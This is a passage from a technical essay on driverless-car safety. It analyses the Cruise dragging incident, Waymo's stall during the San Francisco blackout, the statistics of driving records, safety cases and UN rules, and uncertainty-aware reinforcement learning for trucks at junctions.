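| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk ahead | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
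| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 6.55 m from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A fault monitor triggers a second stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 m further on | 0 |

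Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had requested braking as she landed, but concluded that a human driver would probably not have reacted in time. Koopman objects that the robotaxi had made its task harder by accelerating the whole time she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before the robotaxi arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

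A safety layer that enforced this law could have made a large difference. The robotaxi took about half a second to command braking after she landed. With the same delay and braking of 6 m/s², a car stops in 3.9 metres from 10 mph and 9.8 metres from 18.4 mph. A layer that assumed people move only as fast as they can walk or run might not have helped, since the Nissan threw her into the lane. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them, but it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own, not with each other.

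### Why the robotaxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit and where. The car was to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, and to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, after a less severe side collision.

The software classified this collision as a side impact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid all but one raised leg from the lidar sensors used for this decision, and the software calculated the wrong position for her. Better object recognition would not have changed the response, because the software already treated any unidentified small object as a person.

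The map also had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, so it did not need to move even after a side collision, but because of the error the software did not classify its position as a place to stop. The car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, after the manoeuvre had begun.

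Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The fallback worked as Cruise had designed it, but it responded to a situation that did not exist. In terms of the Simplex proof, the backup policy might well keep the car in the safe set if the woman is beside it, but that does not prove it would do so if she is underneath.

A more cautious design would allow an action only if it is safe in every situation consistent with the sensor data. Here the data were consistent with a person being under the car, so the design would not have allowed it to pull over. Staying still would have blocked a lane and carried some risk of a rear-end collision, but it would not have dragged the woman underneath. Koopman similarly recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone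 who might be underneath.

A much simpler check finally stopped the robotaxi. As the woman's body resisted the car's movement, the wheels began to turn at different speeds. A monitor that compared wheel rotations treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault and triggered a stop. The monitor had no information about pedestrians and did not depend on the lidar or the map. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

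Cruise updated the software and filed a recall. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and the defect was that the car tried to pull over when it should have remained stationary.

### Waymo's power cut: many cautious cars at once

A recall can correct a bad rule in each car, but some problems appear only when many cars follow the same rule. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and forced drivers to swerve around them.

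Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the cause. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this outage, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them. The delays added to the congestion.

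Waymo's account does not give the number of cars that stopped. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report that the fleet had hundreds of cars and that some stalled in junctions and on main roads. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), tow-truck operators say they spent hours removing Waymos. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that the city had heard of Waymos blocking some emergency vehicles, and that he had asked the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

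Such a system can fail quickly. Suppose five people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 10 a minute. At five requests a minute, few cars wait long. If a power cut raises the rate to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 10 minutes for an answer. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the rate eventually falls, but by then those cars are blocking the road.

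Driverless cars can block an ambulance even when none of them malfunctions. Waiting for confirmation at an unlit junction may well be the safest choice for one car, and a proof about that car could show that it never causes a collision. The proof would not cover whether an ambulance can still get through when a hundred other cars make the same choice.

Adding up each car's risk separately also misses the chance that many cars get stuck at once. Suppose each of 500 cars is stuck 1 percent of the time, so that five are stuck on average. If the cars get stuck independently, more than 15 are almost never stuck at the same time. But cars that run the same software and encounter the same power cut do not get stuck independently, so the long-run average could still be five with none stuck on most days and hundreds on one day.

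A safety layer for the fleet would therefore need to limit how many cars can be waiting for help at once. It could, for example, send a car towards a dark junction only if someone is free to answer the car's request or the car has somewhere to wait without blocking traffic. Waymo achieved something similar by pausing the service, but only after the congestion had developed.

Waymo's main technical remedy is to send its cars the time and location of power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This may reduce requests without making the cars less cautious, because the software can use the outage data to interpret a dark signal. If the cars instead needed less evidence before crossing, there would be fewer blockages but possibly more collisions. Waymo has not published figures that would separate these effects, or said whether its validation layer contributed to the stoppages.

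### When a stopped car is not safe

In the wall example, a stopped car is safe forever because nothing else moves. The industry uses a similar idea, the "minimal risk condition", for the state a driverless car should reach after a fault. Despite the name, as Koopman points out, the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily one that minimizes it. Whether that stop is safe depends on where the car is and what is around it.

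A car that stops on a motorway just beyond a bend, for example, relies on the drivers behind to avoid it. Cruise's published review cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 30 m/s, a driver travels 60 to 90 metres in that time and needs another 75 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². If the stopped car becomes visible from only 100 metres away, a driver who cannot change lanes will hit it. If the car stops on a level crossing, even an attentive train driver may be unable to stop in time.

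Cruise's design included several ways to stop. For less serious faults, the car pulled over at the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually and avoided places such as junctions. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane. A basic difficulty with backup policies is that the fallbacks that leave the car in a better place usually need more of its sensors and software to be working.

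| Fallback | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | Enough room ahead and behind | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Remain stopped | A place where the car is not in the way | The car blocks traffic or an ambulance |
| Pull over | An accurate map and the position of everyone nearby | The car hits or drags someone |
| Ask for remote help | A working connection and someone free to answer | Cars wait in a queue |
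| Hand over to a human | An attentive person with time to act | The person responds too late |

Engineers can combine these fallbacks, but improving one can place more demands on another. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. His recommendation to wait for remote staff after a collision would have helped the woman in San Francisco, but it relies on the kind of outside help that ran short in the power cut. Under normal conditions, collisions are rare enough for a small team to handle. An earthquake could cause many at once and cut the mobile network, so the cars would need another fallback that works when remote staff don't respond.

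## Whether a driving record can replace a proof

Driverless cars already carry passengers without a published proof that they are safe, and perhaps they don't need one. If a fleet drives far enough and crashes less often than people do on the same roads, it is safer than human drivers, however its software works. States also license people to drive after a short test, without proof of how they will behave. A driving record also covers much that proofs leave out, such as dirty cameras, wrong maps, worn tyres and drivers who break the rules.

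The strength of this argument depends on how rare the event is. Minor injuries are common enough for a fleet to collect good evidence about them in months, but deaths are too rare for that.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has a constant probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

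(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

The chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent when pn is 2.996, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of n miles would come up less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no events in n miles, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The same rule gave the limit of 3 percent after 100 test runs without a crash.

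NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. To show that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

2.996 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 272 million miles

without a single death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, arrived at 275 million miles from the 2013 rate of 1.09. They warned that the human benchmark moves, since the rate had been 1.73 in 1994. It may be moving again. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to about 303 million miles.

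### Comparing two rates above zero

No large fleet will avoid deaths forever, so sooner or later the comparison is between two rates that are both above zero. This takes far more driving. If H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. A fleet with a rate 20 percent below the human rate of 1.09 would need to drive 11.3 billion miles to demonstrate the difference.

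The number is so large because chance can hide a small difference. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. The fleet's count would typically vary by about 10 either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain a gap of 25. Over 272 million miles, the expected numbers are 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to distinguish by counting deaths. Showing that a fleet is only 5 percent safer would take 215 billion miles.

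A much safer fleet needs far fewer miles. The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths, but an exact calculation gives about 570 million miles for a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths. Common events require even fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They estimated that 100 cars running day and night would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost that far, with and without passengers.

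### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates and percentages.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
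|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even for the smallest count, the 95 percent range for the true reduction is about 85 to 99 percent. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles. The new figures use the same methods and cover nearly five times the distance.

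The evidence is weaker for individual crash types and cities. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that could be due to chance. In Atlanta, it had no crashes with serious injuries, which it reports as a 100 percent reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles.

The reduction is also smaller for rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169, out of 183 injury crashes of all types. Waymo's summary does not separate crashes in which its car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which its car was hit from behind. The distinction matters for a safety layer because one that brakes hard for false alarms would cause more crashes of the second kind.

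### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its count of three crashes with serious injuries or worse includes any fatal ones. The count could still rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The next table gives the highest death rate consistent with each possible number of deaths, at 95 percent confidence.

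| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Only a record with no deaths would bring the limit down to the US average for 2025, and even that record would not bring it below the average.

The national average is a rough benchmark. It includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. It also divides deaths by the miles driven by everyone, so a fleet that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars will look worse than it should beside the national figure. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. Waymo has published a local benchmark for fatal crashes that avoids this mismatch, and plans to use it when it has enough miles.

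Other evidence suggests that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. A 95 percent fall in serious injuries makes a rise in deaths unlikely, unless the cars had an unusual kind of crash that was especially likely to kill. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions are good evidence about the crashes that people have, but they cannot reveal kinds that people rarely have, such as the one in which a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

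### Disputes about the benchmark

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo also carries out the comparison itself, but it replies that federal rules require it to report these crashes and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

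People fail to report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent. Crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82 percent. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so this suggests that the drop in injuries isn't just a result of robotaxis driving empty.

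The choice of human drivers for the comparison is harder to settle. Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a stricter standard. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re did compare its cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than those newer cars, and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars in general. This comparison answers the objection about old cars but doesn't address the one about drunk drivers.

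In comparing its cars with human drivers, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the mileage data to adjust for time of day as well. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the error could favour either the robotaxis or the human drivers, depending on when the robotaxis are busiest.

The comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records would not list such a car either. It therefore doesn't count a crash in which a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, nor does it count a delayed ambulance. The power cut in San Francisco could have done real harm without changing these figures.

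### The record describes the car with its safety layer

Even if these disputes were settled, the record could not show how much a safety layer contributes on its own, because all 271.3 million miles come from the complete system, including Waymo's validation layer and remote staff.

If the layer prevents one serious crash every 10 million miles, the fleet would have had about 27 more without it, or 30 in total instead of three. That is still only about half the number expected from human drivers. If the layer has never prevented a serious crash, the fleet would have had three even without it. The published record is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the layer is needed.

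Removing the safety layer can make an extreme difference. The PS2-RL quadrotor had no safe runs without it. To find out how much a robotaxi depends on its layer, engineers would have to record every trajectory the layer rejects and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. Waymo could do this, but has published no such results.

### New software and new places

The rule of three assumes that p stays constant, as Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher in software reliability, points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The inference holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. For a car, the roads and the traffic must also stay the same.

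Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It defends this as normal practice because studies of automatic emergency braking also combine products from several manufacturers. Pooling measures how the fleet has done so far, but it is a poor way to detect a bad update. If a new version caused serious injuries as often as human drivers do, it would be about 20 times worse than the record to date. After 10 million miles, it would have added about two serious crashes. The pooled total would rise from three to five, and the pooled rate would still be 92 percent lower than that of human drivers.

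The sample is small if it includes only miles driven by the new version. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or about 17 million a month.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers in 17 million miles | What one month can show about a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 64 | A large improvement, if there is one |
| Serious injury or death | 3.6 | Barely better than human, even with no such crash |
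| Death | About 0.2 | A rate below about 16 times the US average, even with no deaths |

Cars can cover more distance in simulation, and Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator, which applies to the road only if the simulator is accurate.

The same problem arises in new places. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. Rare events that affect a whole city at once are a bigger problem, because they violate the assumption that miles are independent. For major earthquakes, the relevant sample size is the number of earthquakes, which another 100 million ordinary miles would not increase.

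A proof about the safety layer still holds when engineers replace the learned driver, but it depends on assumptions about braking, sensors and other road users. A driving record is a good way to check those assumptions. If 271 million miles of recordings contained no car that braked harder than the assumed maximum, harder braking would occur less than about once in 90 million miles under the same conditions.

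### Safety cases

Waymo does not rely on its mileage to decide when a car is ready. It says that the crash data check its judgement afterwards, and that it makes the claim of being "safe enough" before each release through a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with a test, an analysis or a proof. For the claim that a car will not run into the vehicle ahead, part of it might look like this:

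| Narrower claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| A car that keeps the calculated distance can always stop in time | The RSS proof |
| The vehicle ahead will not brake harder than assumed | Recordings of traffic, with assumptions chosen under IEEE 2846 |
| The sensors measure the gap accurately enough | Comparison with independently measured distances |
| The brakes achieve the assumed deceleration | Track tests on wet and dry roads |
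| The software applies the formula correctly | Code verification and tests |
| The car stays safe after release | Monitoring of crashes and near misses |

A proof fits naturally into the first row, but the manufacturer could offer simulations instead. The method's weakness is that no calculation combines the rows into a single probability of a crash. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether a row is missing, and the person who writes the case usually works for the company selling the car.

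UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It does not prescribe a technology or a crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data, and also calls for an argument that these components are safe. Developers following it can use measures such as redundant components and monitors. Neither document requires a formal proof or a separate safety layer.

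### The UN regulations

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, an authority approves a type of vehicle and other member countries recognise the approval. The 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs, produces global technical regulations that each country brings into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can adopt all or part of such a regulation, or notify the forum that it cannot.

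Regulation 185, under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

Both texts require a safety case, an audited safety management system, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the global regulation sets no single performance figure.

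The official summaries list neither a formal proof nor a separate safety layer among the requirements. The closest provision is a June amendment proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), under which manufacturers would describe how the system responds to failures, with examples such as fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and switching the automated function off. A manufacturer with a safety layer could describe it there. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, calls the approach "technology neutral", which is consistent with a rule that doesn't prescribe an architecture.

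The standard in the UN text is a "competent and careful human driver", and a proposed guidance note collected by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain how they apply it. This standard is stricter than the one in Waymo's comparison, which is an average that includes drunk drivers. A company could therefore have far fewer crashes than the public and still have to argue separately that its cars meet the UN standard.

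The rules will probably change as the technology does. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, describes them as a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group plans to discuss end-to-end systems and the safety-case provisions at its meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029.

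## An agent that estimates its own uncertainty: the Chalmers and Volvo experiments

A learned driver will sometimes meet conditions that its fleet's driving record does not cover. Hoel and colleagues wanted the agent to detect such situations and switch to a simple backup policy. Their papers from 2020 and 2021 deal with two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that more data would not remove, such as whether a car is about to emerge from behind a building. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's lack of knowledge about a situation, which more training could reduce. An agent trained only among law-abiding drivers has high epistemic uncertainty about a car going at twice the speed limit.

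### Ten networks with fixed random parts

The method builds on deep Q-learning, a form of RL in which a neural network estimates a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each action a in state s. The Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. A standard deep Q-network (DQN) agent picks the action with the highest Q-value in every situation, and its output doesn't show whether its training included similar situations.

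Hoel and colleagues replaced the single network with ten. Network k estimates

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a),

where f_k and p_k are neural networks that both start with random weights. Training adjusts f_k but never changes p_k. The fixed part is a randomized prior function, which Hoel and colleagues took from earlier work by Osband and colleagues, and β sets its weight. Each new experience enters each network's training data with a probability of one half, so the ten networks also learn from different samples.

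Suppose the fixed parts of three networks contribute 4, −2 and 1 in a familiar situation where the correct Q-value is 6. Training has adjusted the trained parts to contribute 2, 8 and 5, so all three networks estimate 6. In an unfamiliar situation, training has not adjusted the trained parts to offset the fixed ones. If the fixed parts now contribute 3, −5 and 2 and the trained parts 4, 7 and 1, the estimates are 7, 2 and 3, and their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

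The 2020 paper measures disagreement by the coefficient of variation,

c(s, a) = (standard deviation of the ten Q-values) / (their mean).

The agent takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those with c below a threshold. If no action qualifies, the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

### A stopped vehicle and a speeding car

Hoel and colleagues trained this agent in the traffic simulator SUMO to drive a 16-metre truck and trailer on a three-lane one-way road. The truck's top speed was 25 m/s, and the 25 cars around it had target speeds of 15 to 35 m/s. By the end of training, c was about 0.01 for the actions chosen in ordinary traffic, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.02. The reward was at most 1 per step and the discount factor was 0.99, which limited the return to 100, so the threshold allowed a standard deviation of at most 2.

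In the first test outside the training distribution (the range of situations in training), a vehicle had stopped 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The DQN agent braked too late and hit it. The ten networks' average also favoured holding speed, which would have led to a collision. But c rose above 0.02 as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked hard. It needs 78 metres to stop from 25 m/s at 4 m/s², well within that range.

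In the second test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the neighbouring lane, while a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake. The DQN agent changed lanes and caused a collision because the speeding car could not brake in time. Changing lanes also had the highest mean Q-value across the ten networks, but c was above 0.025 for that action and about 0.015 for staying in the lane and braking gently. With the ten networks, the truck therefore stayed in its lane and overtook after the car had passed.

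These values are close to the threshold, so a somewhat looser setting might have allowed the lane change. Oncoming vehicles were much easier to detect, with c consistently above 0.2. The paper describes such situations individually and gives no collision rate for a larger set of them.

A second 2020 paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg), applied the method to junctions. The agent was trained among cars that aimed for 8 to 12 m/s and tested with cars at up to 20 m/s. A threshold of 0.2 prevented every collision in the 100 test episodes that resembled training, and most collisions at higher speeds. In one familiar-looking episode, c had risen well before the crash, while the agent was failing to brake. According to the paper, c rises because such events are rare in training, so the trained parts of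 the networks never learn to offset the fixed parts for them.

### Learning the spread of possible returns

Disagreement between networks does not capture aleatoric uncertainty. Ten well-trained networks can all estimate an action's expected return as 8 when the action has a 90% chance of returning 10 and a 10% chance of causing a crash with a return of −10.

For the 2021 paper, Hoel and colleagues therefore also trained networks to estimate quantiles of the return. The quantile Z_τ(s, a) is the value that the return falls below with probability τ. For example, if Z₀.₁ is −4, the return has a 10 percent chance of falling below −4. The network takes τ as an extra input, so it can estimate any quantile.

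Training compares the estimate with a sampled target:

δ = r + γ Z_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a).

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there and τ′ is another randomly chosen quantile. Training weights the error by τ if the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ if it is too high. For τ = 0.1, overestimates count nine times as much as underestimates, which pushes the estimate down until about one target in ten lies below it.

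Estimating this spread does not by itself make an agent drive carefully. In one test, a truck approached a junction with little crossing traffic and a blocked view. The DQN agent collided in 10.7 percent of episodes and the quantile agent in 10.8 percent. Both drove through at full speed if they detected no car, because that policy had the highest average return. The quantile agent's estimates included the possible crash, but its policy used only their mean.

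Hoel and colleagues then trained a quantile agent to maximise the average of the worst half of its possible returns, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The truck now slowed where its view was blocked, and collisions fell to 0.1 percent. The average episode lengthened from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

### Two thresholds and a backup policy

Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN) combine the two methods. Each of the ten networks estimates the quantiles of the return and has its own fixed random part:

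Z_k,τ(s, a) = f_k,τ(s, a) + β p_k,τ(s, a).

The agent picks the action with the highest average over all networks and quantiles, and takes it only if

Var_τ(E_k[Z_k,τ(s, a)]) < σ_a² and Var_k(E_τ[Z_k,τ(s, a)]) < σ_e².

The first condition measures aleatoric uncertainty by averaging over the networks and taking the spread between quantiles. The second measures epistemic uncertainty by averaging over the quantiles and taking the spread between networks. The invented example below uses three networks with two quantiles each.

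| Situation | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Variance between quantiles | Variance between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may turn off or cross the truck's path | −2 and 8 | −2 and 8 | −2 and 8 | 25 | 0 |
| A car is much faster than any in training | 7 and 7 | 3 and 3 | −1 and −1 | 0 | 10.7 |

The average is 3 in both rows, so an agent that used only the average would treat the two situations alike.

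If either condition fails, the backup policy stops the truck before the junction, provided it can still do so by braking at 3 m/s². If it can't, the truck carries out the agent's action, because stopping in the middle of the junction could cause more collisions. At 15 m/s the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop, so once it is closer to the junction than that, the thresholds no longer affect what it does.

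The thresholds therefore do not guarantee that control switches to the backup policy while it can still recover, which the Simplex architecture requires. Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle to have a better backup policy, but the timing of the switch would still matter.

### The junction tests

The main tests used a 12-metre truck that had to give way at a busy junction with a partly blocked view. It started 200 metres away at 15 m/s, and once per second the agent chose to stop, hold its speed or go. A car entered the simulation every two seconds on average, with a target speed of 10 to 15 m/s. Some cars turned right and others crossed the truck's path. The cars did not react to the truck, which made collisions more common and differences between agents easier to measure. An episode ended when the truck had crossed, after a collision, or after 100 seconds.

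Hoel and colleagues trained each type of agent five times with different random seeds and tested every agent on the same 1,000 episodes. The table gives averages over the five seeds.

| Agent | Thresholds | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ten networks without quantiles | None | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Quantiles, one network | None | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Quantiles, one network | σ_a = 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
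| EQN | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | σ_a = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | σ_a = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | σ_a = 1.5, σ_e = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

EQN reduced collisions from 4.0 to 0.9 percent with almost no delay, before any uncertainty threshold was in use. The improvement came from better training, since the agent was not yet rejecting actions it was uncertain about.

The two thresholds together prevented the remaining collisions but made the average crossing 53 percent longer. Nearly all of the delay came from the aleatoric threshold. The epistemic threshold added another 1.7 seconds and eliminated the last 0.3 percent of collisions, which suggests that these happened in situations that were rare in training. But in ordinary traffic, a single quantile network with a threshold did about as well as EQN with the aleatoric threshold alone, and caused less delay. The main reason to use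 ten networks is therefore to handle unfamiliar situations. Training them took 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 12 for DQN.

### Traffic faster than in training

Hoel and colleagues created such situations by gradually raising the maximum speed of the crossing cars from 15 to 25 m/s. The truck started close to the junction at 7 m/s with a clear view, so hidden cars could not explain the results.

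The gap the truck needs depends heavily on the approaching car's speed. A car 60 metres away arrives in 4 seconds at 15 m/s but in 2.4 seconds at 25 m/s. If the truck accelerates at its maximum of 1 m/s², it covers 36 metres in 4 seconds and about 20 metres in 2.4 seconds. An agent that has learned to accept a 60-metre gap may therefore drive into the path of the faster car.

Without an epistemic threshold, collisions increased sharply with traffic speed. In one example, the ensemble agent pulled out in front of a car travelling at 23 m/s, causing a crash that a threshold prevented. A strict enough threshold kept collisions close to zero even in the fastest traffic, for both EQN and the ten networks without quantiles. This required enough networks and a large enough weight, β, on their fixed parts. When β was small, the networks disagreed too little for the agent to detect the faster cars.

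Timeouts increased as collisions fell, because the truck often waited at the junction until the 100 seconds ran out. Waiting for one speeding car to pass is sensible, but if most of the traffic is faster than in training, the agent may remain uncertain indefinitely, since it does not learn during the test. A real truck would then need another way to proceed, or it would block the road as the robotaxis did in the San Francisco power cut.

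### How much zero collisions can show

By the rule of three, 1,000 episodes without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 0.3 percent per crossing. At that upper limit, a truck that crossed ten such junctions a day would crash about once a month. The five trained agents completed 5,000 runs in total, but they all faced the same 1,000 episodes, so the runs are not independent and the bound is not five times tighter.

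The bound also assumes that engineers fixed the thresholds before the test. Hoel and colleagues report results for six EQN settings on the same episodes, and two of the settings had no collisions. Choosing the best setting after seeing these results makes that setting look somewhat safer than it would be on new episodes.

The thresholds have no direct safety meaning either. They limit the spread of returns, so if engineers doubled every reward, they would have to double σ_a and σ_e to get the same behaviour. The aleatoric check also uses only 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at τ = 1/32, or about 3 percent. If the estimated quantiles were exact, a crash with a probability of 2 percent would lie below the lowest one and add nothing to the variance. The network's estimates are smoother than exact quantiles, so such a risk may still affect the variance, but there is no guarantee that it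 will.

Engineers can adjust the thresholds after training, but they may have to do so again for every new kind of road. In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) warn that preset thresholds may suit only specific scenarios and can still fail unexpectedly. In their design, the learned agent drives only when its networks, on average, rate its action at least as highly as a baseline policy's action, and when enough of the individual networks agree. Engineers still choose how many must agree, and the comparison fails if most of the networks overrate the same bad action.

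### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. They all receive the same input, so a danger that does not change the input cannot change their disagreement. The input to Hoel and colleagues' networks consists of each vehicle's position, speed and heading, so it includes a speeding car's unusually high speed but not whether the road is wet. If the truck approaches the same traffic at the same speed, each of the ten networks gives the same output on ice as on dry asphalt, and adding networks or increasing β would not change that.

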